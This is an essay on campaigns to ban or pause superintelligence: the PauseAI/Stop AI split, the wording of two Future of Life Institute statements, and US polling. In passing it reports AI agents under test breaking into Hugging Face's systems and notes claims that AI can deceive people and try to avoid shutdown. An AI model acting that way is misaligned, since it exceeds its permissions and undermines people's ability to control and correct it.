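Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI told Transformer that they did so because PauseAI's leaders wouldn't let them hold illegal protests. This is only PauseAI's account, but it fits Reichstadter's later protests. In February 2025 police arrested him and two other Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and that September he went on hunger strike outside an AI company.

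The two groups also disagree about how long a ban should last, but there is no good evidence that this caused the split. Stop AI justifies breaking the law by saying that AGI could arrive within a year or two and that criminal records won't matter if everyone is dead. That argument would work just as well for a ban of only ten years, and someone who wanted a permanent ban could still prefer to write to Congress.

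In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices because of threats from a person linked to Stop AI. Stop AI said one of its senior members had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced his actions and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding.

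Pause AI and Stop AI came under scrutiny again in April 2026, after somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence and had removed both its founders the previous year.

Da Rui and Fournes draw on Bill Moyer, an American activist who thought movements need rebels as well as organisers and people who work inside institutions. On that theory, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban could help PauseAI by making a temporary one look moderate. But that does little to help PauseAI when journalists write about both groups after an attack. Da Rui and Fournes think being associated with violence could be catastrophic for their movement, and say PauseAI won't ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence.

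### Why PauseAI disowned PauseAI US

PauseAI US became a charity in its own right in December 2024 (Elmore 2024, *AMA*). In late 2025, PauseAI still named it as one of the national organisations in its network. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes were telling potential funders that PauseAI US had different leaders and a different approach. Later that year, PauseAI wrote to its supporters that it no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US.

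It said its reason was how those leaders treated people. PauseAI wants its members to criticise what people do without attacking their character, and considers such attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, the organisation had promised to be respectful, rely on evidence and act in good faith.

Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for an AI company, and she publicly tells individuals so. In a discussion below the funding appeal, one critic complained that she had compared him to a supporter of slavery after he went to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, defended her general approach, arguing that some scepticism is useful because people who join AI companies otherwise receive almost nothing but praise on social media. In her interview with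 Shapira, Elmore also argued for jailing AI developers.

Some supporters of a pause disliked Elmore's behaviour but rejected PauseAI's reasoning. They argued that people have to judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, and that it is absurd to treat this as a kind of violence. PauseAI could have objected to unfair or cruel attacks without forbidding all criticism of character.

The break between the two organisations seems to have had nothing to do with how long a pause should last. Both want it to last until AI is safe and under some form of democratic oversight. PauseAI requires that safety be *provable*, which sounds stricter, but neither side gave this as a reason for the break.

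### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter of 10 August to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) cited OpenAI's loss of control and the first use of AI to create new viruses, which he feared could lead to biological weapons. These events are strong evidence that companies can lose control of systems much weaker than superintelligence. They don't show whether the problem is permanent, so people who say "not yet" and people who say "never" could both cite them.

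The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the means to slow AI development. They did not ask for a ban, whether "not yet" or "never". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request, though he would have been more explicit about the risk of extinction. He thought the letter went about as far as it could without losing signers. He also thought it showed that many employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon and are terrified of the consequences.

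Being able to slow down would help with any ban, but a company could support developing that ability and then never use it. Elmore, by contrast, told Shapira that people shouldn't make the problem worse before they have a plan, which rules out continuing at a slower pace in the meantime.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. About four days later, PauseAI US brought volunteers to Washington to meet their representatives. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes similar meetings the group had organised earlier, along with a lobbying workshop and a protest at the Capitol. Elmore said congressional offices were far more receptive than before Coxon's resignation and suddenly wanted details.

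Shapira had a similar experience. A few weeks before the resignation, congressional staff told him that a treaty was out of the question. Afterwards, staff asked how much money the government's AI safety institute should get. These are campaigners' own accounts of a few meetings, and asking about an institute's budget is far from supporting a ban. Still, the accounts suggest that the events of the summer changed what politicians were willing to discuss.

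Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a US Senate candidate who had previously favoured regulation, now supported a pause in AI development.

There is no sign that any established group changed its position on duration in response. Stop AI was already asking for a permanent ban. In January 2026 it described its aim on social media as a "permanent global ban" on superintelligence, and the following month UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reported that it wanted a permanent, binding international ban that also covered AGI. PauseAI US kept its demand for a pause, but Elmore said her volunteers now had to help congressional staff compare detailed legislation, whereas before they had spent their time explaining why AI was dangerous.

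## How the wording of joint statements lets both camps sign

Johnnie Moore thinks creating superintelligent machines is immoral, and Yoshua Bengio wants to advance towards them safely, but both have signed two joint statements that ask for superintelligence to be prohibited. The Future of Life Institute organised both statements, releasing the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which also covers many other AI issues, on 4 March 2026. Their order matters because the wording changed between the two. The Institute's web page for the Statement's press release is now dated 27 March 2026, so the Statement can wrongly appear to have come second.

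### "Not lifted before"

The Future of Life Institute's Statement asks for a ban on developing superintelligence that is "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Most scientists in the field must agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it.

These words make consensus and buy-in necessary for lifting the ban, but not sufficient. Similarly, a rule that nobody may drive before turning 17 doesn't give every 17-year-old a licence, because they still have to pass a test. A government could keep the ban after both conditions were met without going against anything the signers had asked for.

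Someone who says "never" can therefore sign honestly. She may expect that scientists or the public will never agree, or she may think that both conditions could be met but that good reasons to keep the ban would remain.

The buy-in condition is particularly useful to people who oppose superintelligence on principle, because voters can withhold support for any reason. Suppose that in 2045 nearly every expert accepts a method of control, but 60% of voters still say no. Some want humans to go on governing themselves, and others think God gave humans a task they may not hand over. The ban would stay, and the scientists who signed the Statement in 2025 would not have had to endorse either reason. But this protection would disappear if the voters changed their minds.

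### "Prohibited until"

Under the heading "No Superintelligence Race", *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for superintelligence development to be "prohibited until" scientists broadly agree that it "can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

| Scientific consensus | Public buy-in | Statement: "not lifted before" | Declaration: "prohibited until" |
|---|---|---|---|
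| No | No | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| Yes | No | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| No | Yes | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| Yes | Yes | Ban may end or stay | Ban ends, as most people would read it |

Only the last row differs, and even there "until" suggests that the ban will end but doesn't guarantee it. There is no contradiction in saying that a bridge is closed until engineers have inspected it, and perhaps for longer. But a driver who saw only "closed until inspected" on a sign would expect to cross after the inspection. Similarly, someone who supported a superintelligence ban on the Declaration's terms could reasonably expect it to end once the conditions were met.

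The change from "will" to "can" also makes the Declaration's condition easier to meet. Suppose scientists agree that a patient team could build superintelligence safely in 15 years, but expect that the companies and armies actually building it would rush. Their agreement would satisfy the Declaration's condition about science but not the Statement's, which depends on what the builders will do.

The change may not have been deliberate. When the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement, its press release already described the demand as a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable". Moore signed both versions, so the word "until" did not deter at least one person who calls superintelligence immoral.

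Other parts of the Declaration would still apply after governments had lifted the ban on superintelligence. Humanity "must remain in control", developers must not design AI that can resist shutdown or improve itself autonomously, and AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". If people could never switch a superintelligence off and manage without it, building one would break the last principle, even if it treated them well. A humanist who says "never" might find more to like in these principles than in the Statement. However, the Declaration also lets humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI, so they could still hand over a great deal.

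Ordinary readers may not notice these differences, and may read both texts as a promise to lift the ban. Journalists who covered the Statement on the day of its release described it differently. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported a call for an end to development, though it also quoted the press release's "until" as if it came from the Statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban until the technology could be deployed safely, and Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) described a pause until somebody had proved it safe and controllable. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* came closer to the Statement's wording, describing a ban "unless some conditions are met". Three of these four stories replaced "not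 lifted before" with "until", though a few news stories can't show how most people understood the Statement.

### What the signers thought they were signing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Future of Life Institute that the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. On his reading, a developer with adequate safety measures could presumably go ahead. Bengio similarly described what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence".

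Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Business School in Australia, read the same sentence almost the opposite way. In an article for The Conversation, she wrote that the Statement she had signed was "not a call for a temporary pause". She called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and then quoted it, including its conditions. *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, her article for her business school, was milder. It described a prohibition until scientists agreed on how to build superintelligence safely and with democratic oversight, and it urged people to "pause, reflect, and govern wisely". In it, she also asked under what safeguards superintelligence could be justified, if humanity should build it at all.

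Russell and Williams both exaggerate. The Statement explicitly calls for a prohibition, so it's odd to deny that it is a ban, but the ban isn't unequivocal because it has two conditions.

If Moore and Yuval Noah Harari are right that superintelligence is "completely unnecessary", there would be little reason to lift the ban even after its conditions were met. The actor Stephen Fry went further, saying that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If so, any scientific consensus that people can control it would be wrong, and Fry had in effect signed a call for a permanent ban.

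Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, wrote that nobody should unleash such a technology "until and unless" its "developers and their funders know" that it can't escape human control. Taken literally, this would leave the judgement to the people who stand to profit from the technology, whereas the Statement leaves it to scientists and the public.

Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, seems to have had a different technology in mind. He supports specific tools for curing diseases, but said that what the big companies mean by "superintelligence" is AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising. Chatbots far less capable than superintelligence can do these things, so a ban on superintelligence wouldn't prevent them, and proof that superintelligence would stay under control wouldn't satisfy him.

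Some people signed the Statement even though they would have worded it differently. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of MIRI did so to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", and Mowshowitz felt the same. He reads the Statement narrowly, as a demand that nobody take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under conditions anything like today's. Its loudest critics doubted in 2025 that superintelligence would arrive within a few years. If they were right, he argued, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development during that time. Sriram Krishnan, then at the White House, nevertheless called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

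### The critic who would have preferred "never"

Dean Ball objected to the Statement, but in an online argument that Mowshowitz reproduced, he accepted that there was some sense in comparing it to early calls for the abolition of slavery. He wrote that he would have "remained silent" if it had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under that condition.

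The words "until proven safe" don't appear in the Statement. Ball changed "not lifted before" to "until", as most of those journalists did, and "broad scientific consensus" to proof, which is a much stricter requirement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised. He imagined the drafters had added the condition as a compromise to make the Statement more appealing to people like Ball. Mowshowitz thought most people would see it that way too, and he suspected that Ball would also have objected to an unconditional "never".

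Ball's preference makes more sense than it first seems. A person who says humanity should never do something is expressing a value, and nobody has to design a test for that. A condition raises practical questions, such as who runs the tests and whether researchers need permission for experiments in the meantime. But a permanent ban is simpler than a conditional one mainly until someone tries to turn it into law. Officials would then face most of the same questions, because they would still have to decide which research came too close to superintelligence.

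Max Tegmark answered Ball's wider complaint, that the Statement was too vague to carry out, by saying that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He has a point, because everyone could see that a seven-year-old in a coal mine was a child at work, and lawmakers could settle the borderline cases later. A ban on superintelligence has to work before anyone has seen a clear case of it. That makes the details more urgent for whoever drafts the law, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to demand a ban first.

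One critic's reaction is weak evidence of how moderates in general respond. But it suggests that adding an exit to a ban may not win people over, since some opponents may object more to the testing and licensing that an exit requires than to the ban itself.

### How the Declaration got its signers

According to the Institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the Institute and its guests drafted the Declaration over several workshops. They ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans, which the Institute dates to 26–28 January 2026.

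Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, for The Verge, that about 90 people gathered in a Marriott hotel without knowing who else would be there. They included church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and organisers from the left of the Democratic Party. Tegmark had invited several of them personally. Nobody came from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs a programme at the Institute, said this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate other meetings about AI's effects on society.

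The organisers' event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists participants from MIRI, PauseAI US, Evitable and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's communications director, Aguirre opened the meeting by calling the race to replace people immoral as well as misguided, and he wanted the participants to produce a declaration before they left.

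The attendees agreed on 33 principles, or 34 by the count in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Nguyen reports that 94% of them approved even the Declaration's least popular position, so only about five people can have withheld approval. Joe Allen, of Humans First, was surprised by how quickly such a mixed group agreed. Javorsky kept hearing people say that if they got this wrong, they wouldn't get to debate their other differences.

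The wording of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* made agreement easier. In the version dated New Orleans, only the Institute signs the preamble, and the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles that follow. The preamble criticizes people who advocate "altering or replacing humanity itself", but none of the principles mentions human enhancement. Someone who supports Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for smarter researchers could therefore sign alongside someone who considers that plan eugenics.

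The most surprising signer is Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported in November that he would lead a new superintelligence team at the company. A month later, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised not to continue developing any system that might "run away from us". His name was on the Declaration's website by 23 November 2026, although the Declaration would prohibit developing superintelligence.

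Suleyman may think that his team's work will fall short of what the Declaration means by superintelligence, or he may agree only with the spirit of the clause. He might also hope that Microsoft will be the company that gives scientists good reason to agree that superintelligence can be safe. A company can hope to meet a condition that begins with "until", but Suleyman would find it very hard to keep his job if he signed a statement that said "never".

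The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the AFL-CIO labour federation, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* with a supplement dated 4 March 2026. In it, the institute supports the spirit of the principles and affirms their five headings. It adds that work is "an essential element of human dignity" and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. It also asks for eight kinds of policy, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research and development.

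The supplement doesn't mention superintelligence. Its concern about workers losing their jobs would apply even to a perfectly safe superintelligence, which could displace more people than any earlier machine. The Tech Institute could therefore end up opposing superintelligence permanently, or accepting it with the right protections for workers.

Members of the public can support the Declaration with even less commitment. *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), a petition from the international campaigning organisation Ekō, asks people to endorse only the five headings, such as "Keep Humans in Charge". The superintelligence clause is in a linked document that signatories needn't open. Ekō hopes for a million signatures, but even that many would be weak evidence of support for a ban.

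### What shared wording gains and postpones

Lawyers call this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized". The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described it in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, which explains that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two judges might rule that police needed a warrant to search a house, although one cares most about privacy and the other about limiting the state. When people disagree about an abstract question, they move to a more particular one. Sunstein thinks this helps keep a society stable and lets people with very different beliefs show each other respect. He extended the idea beyond the courts to democratic discussion in his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*.

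The two joint statements fit this description where the present is concerned. Moore and Bengio needn't settle whether superintelligence is wrong in itself, because they can agree that no company should build it this year. Mowshowitz and the Institute both stress "common knowledge", which means people know others share their view and know that the others know it. A senator who privately wants a ban may hesitate to propose one if she thinks she is alone, but she can see that she has company from a list of signatories that runs from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice.

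*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes a second kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract phrase but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. People writing a constitution can all support "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about whether it protects burning a flag. Similarly, signers of the joint statements agree on "safely" and "strong public buy-in" but would disagree about whether a 2% risk of extinction is safe enough, or whether 55% of the vote in a referendum is strong buy-in. The Statement has no equivalent of a constitutional court to decide what "safely" means.

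Suppose the world reaches the last row of the table in 2045, with scientific consensus and public buy-in, under a law that copied one of these texts. If the law copied the Statement, people who say "never" could fairly point out that the Statement had set only a minimum, and legislators would have to decide from scratch. If it copied the Declaration, people who say "not yet" could claim that the ban had served its purpose and should end. People who say "never" could still object, but they would have to explain why they had supported a law containing the word "until".

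The signature counts can't settle that argument in advance, because the signers endorsed a ban for now, or at least its spirit, and nobody asked them what should happen if the conditions were met. AFP reported more than 700 signers when the Statement came out on 22 October 2025. Three days later, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), which attacked the Statement as an outright prohibition, put the number at over 30,000, and the Future of Life Institute's October newsletter gave almost 65,000. The institute's petition page lists 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed through Ekō, in an undated count from July 2026 at the latest and possibly much earlier. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had 908 named signers and 313 organisations on 23 November 2026.

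Organisers can attract other signers by asking for less. More than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", the letter of 29 July 2026 that asked only for the means to slow AI development. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes the letter's request as vague. Both people who hope to build superintelligence in five years and people who hope nobody ever builds it could sign such a letter.

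Sunstein's account suggests that campaigners who want something firmer should be more specific. For example, they could ask legislators to ban training runs above a stated size for the next three years, without saying whether superintelligence should be banned forever. Both camps could support such a limit for their own reasons, and inspectors would know what to look for. The proposal would probably attract fewer celebrity signatories, and Suleyman would find it harder to sign.

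## What the public prefers and how campaigns speak to it

Most people have never signed a statement about superintelligence, so signature counts reveal little about public opinion. Polls are more informative, but many pollsters ask whether people want a ban without asking how long it should last. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute paid for a survey that distinguished "not yet" from "never". Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that carried it out, published the full results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Between 29 September and 5 October, the firm asked 2,000 American adults about "expert-level AI", which is roughly AGI, and "superhuman AI", which is roughly superintelligence.

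The figures for expert-level AI come from *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary by the sponsor, the Future of Life Institute. The split for superhuman AI comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
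| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| Total opposed for now | 57% | 64% |
| "Never" as a share of those opposed | about 30% | about 47% |

Total opposition was seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, but the share saying "never" was 13 points higher. People seem more willing to rule out AI permanently if it would surpass humans than if it would only match them.

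This fits the humanist objection to superintelligence, but it fits fear of losing control just as well. The long descriptions that people read first may also explain part of the difference. The description of expert-level AI included teaching university courses and "significant risks", while the one of superhuman AI included outmanoeuvring human organisations, perhaps in a military campaign, and "extreme risks". Both also included benefits.

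Majorities thought those benefits were good reasons to build superhuman AI. For example, 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason. Since 64% opposed building it for now, at least 31% of adults held both views (64 + 67 − 100). Most of these people could probably accept a ban that ends, though some may have answered "never".

Opposition to superhuman AI was strongest (72%) among people who did well on a test of what AI can already do, and weakest (49%) among those who did badly. But the test's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and try to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured how much people had heard about the dangers.

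### What people might mean by "never"

The same month, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison came closer to asking about opposition on principle. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that just over a quarter of 2,519 adults agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its potential benefits. Only 7% agreed strongly, and about half disagreed. The question was about AI in general, and the researchers had given self-driving cars and photo apps as examples. Some people who say "never" to superintelligence may therefore object to AI as such, including tools that both camps would allow.

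Some people may also choose "never" because it is the angriest answer available. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) warned that many Americans hate AI with a "visceral passion" that multiple-choice answers struggle to capture. In its own survey of voters, 36% called AI a big threat and 8% found it exciting.

A better question would ask people whether they would still say "never" if scientists agreed on how to make superintelligence safe and controllable. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a similar question about medicine. It asked 1,397 adults what they would want if AI were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Most (81%) wanted both AI and a human, while 14% would rely on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. Proof seems to make most people willing to accept AI's help, but not to let it replace the human. This is only weak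 evidence about superintelligence, though, because far less is at stake in a medical scan.

### When "never" isn't on the list

In its press release on the 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That figure includes the 30% who answered "never" to the same question. Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from the Institute, put the 30% directly under its headline. A reader of the press release would think that nearly two-thirds of Americans want a ban that could be lifted, but only about a third chose that option.

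Other pollsters offered respondents only one kind of ban. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports how 1,004 likely voters answered a question that closely followed the wording of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions the institute asked 1,007 likely voters. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters.

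| Poll | How long the ban would last | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 2023 | Not stated | 63% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Until research proves more powerful systems safe | 63% | 17%, who preferred no regulation |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Permanently for superintelligence, with a temporary pause on other advanced AI | 68% | 25% |

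In each poll, between 63% and 69% supported a ban, whatever its length. The samples, dates and proposals differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most people respond to the idea of a ban and pay little attention to how long it would last.

The 68% in the Data for Progress poll therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of voters belong to the "never" camp. Many of them might have preferred a conditional ban if the pollsters had offered one. Opinion could also have hardened in the year after the 2025 survey, when the Hugging Face attack took place. And because the question combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause, the result doesn't show which part people supported.

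Leaving out "never" also makes disagreement hard to interpret. Someone who wants a permanent ban could agree with "prohibited until" because she wants a prohibition now, or disagree because she rejects the "until". The 9% who disagreed in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll could therefore include both people who want superintelligence soon and people who never want it.

Journalists can report a poll as support for a permanent ban even though its question didn't specify a duration. PC Gamer wrote in its headline that 63% wanted to prevent superintelligence "from ever being achieved", but the article quotes a question about whether regulation should aim at "delaying" it.

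Support for a ban depends much more on the alternative that pollsters offer than on how long the ban would last. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 63% preferred a ban on all AI systems more powerful than existing ones to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to mandatory safety measures, which 66% chose. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban mainly as a rejection of having no rules. That is plausible, but a ban on superintelligence alone might have done better. The institute's charts call the proposal "an outright ban", although the question said such systems would be illegal "for the time being".

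In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. This sounds like "not yet", but many of these respondents must also have preferred safety measures to a ban. They may have expected the measures to ensure that control, since they were told in the question that models would need guardrails to stop AI from evading human control.

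Polls on stopping or slowing AI in general also vary with the wording. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% support for pausing some AI research, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's earlier polls. It suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the gap. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll from mid-September 2026 in which 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that a CBS and YouGov poll a few days later found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely.

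That month, Bryson Gillette again asked voters about superintelligence itself. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it. She gives no figures on how long they wanted companies stopped, and voters who opposed companies building it might still accept a government project.

All of these polls questioned Americans, while a lasting ban would also need support in China and elsewhere.

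### Which slogans reach which people

Safety slogans such as "pause until it's safe" can appeal to people who like technology but don't trust the companies building it. They work about equally well across parties. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted companies to demonstrate control first.

Sanders uses the language of safety to argue for a permanent ban. Axios quotes his call for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence". But in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he says he wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control". A listener could reasonably conclude that a controllable superintelligence would be acceptable.

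Sanders also says that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not determine humanity's future. This message about power suits left-wing voters, but it may also appeal to right-wing populists. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon already both oppose data centres.

Campaigners address parents, religious believers and workers with slogans about staying human. The Future of Life Institute contrasts a "pro-human" future with a "race to replace" people. In its February poll, 80% chose AI that serves people without replacing them over fast development with few rules. The share was 89% among Harris voters and 73% among Trump voters. The pro-human option also included privacy rights, protection for children and legal accountability for companies, so the poll can't show whether people were drawn by the idea of staying human or by those measures.

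"Don't replace us" can also sound like a slogan about jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the article, worries most about self-driving trucks. The slogan is useful to people who say "never" because a proof that superintelligence was safe wouldn't help him. But neither would a ban on superintelligence, since a much weaker system can drive a truck.

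Campaigners who attack "the race" are partly addressing AI companies, whose leaders say they can't stop alone. The slogan fits "not yet" best, because it implies that a slower and more cooperative project might be acceptable. A drawback is that many Americans think of a race with China that they want to win. CBS News found that most think the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the 2025 survey, 59% thought competing with other countries was a good reason to build superhuman AI.

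Competing with China matters less to the public than keeping control of AI, though. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half said that competing with China was very or extremely important, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats. Campaigners speaking to Republicans would probably do better to talk about keeping control of AI than to criticise the race with China.

The 2025 survey comes closest to ranking these arguments. Bryson Gillette asked whether various risks were good reasons not to build superhuman AI. Extinction and loss of control each got 66%, the replacement of human decision-making and the concentration of power each got 65%, and the transformation of society and its values came last at 61%. So campaigners may lose little support by choosing one argument over another, although respondents may simply have agreed with each reason as it came up.

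The choice could matter much more after someone solved alignment, when only some of these objections would remain.

### How opponents restate the demand

Sriram Krishnan labeled the 2025 Statement "Stop AI", which left out the conditions for lifting the ban and made it sound like a ban on all AI rather than just superintelligence. In polls, roughly two-thirds of Americans support some kind of ban on superintelligence, but very few want to stop AI completely, partly because most hope for medical breakthroughs. The label could therefore be effective, since a voter who supports banning superintelligence might oppose a campaign that she thinks would take away her chatbot.

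Campaigners sometimes make it easier for their opponents to portray them as against all AI. One group calls itself Stop AI, and PauseAI's name doesn't make clear that the group would leave almost all existing AI legal.

Other opponents attack the reasons for a ban. Transformer reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before the Statement came out. Axios describes critics who see talk of doom as hype for the AI industry. These attacks could weaken arguments based on risk, but they don't address objections on principle.

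President Trump rejected Sanders's ban because he wants America to lead the AI race, according to The Blaze. His argument may have more support on the right. In the Politico poll, right-leaning voters favoured a pause by only 44% to 40%, while left-leaning voters favoured one by 58% to 28%.

### Would "never" persuade fewer people?

Campaigners might expect "never" to frighten off moderates, or "not yet" to sound half-hearted. These results can't be used to tell who is right, because none comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people to hear the case for either a temporary or a permanent ban.

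Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, more than several of these pollsters questioned in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65% support. Both groups should read the same definition of superintelligence and choose from the same alternatives, including mandatory safety measures, since that option changed the results so much in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The researchers could then show everyone the "stop AI" version of the demand and ask again, because a message that wins 65% at first but drops to 45% after one hostile advertisement would be less useful than one that stays at 60%.
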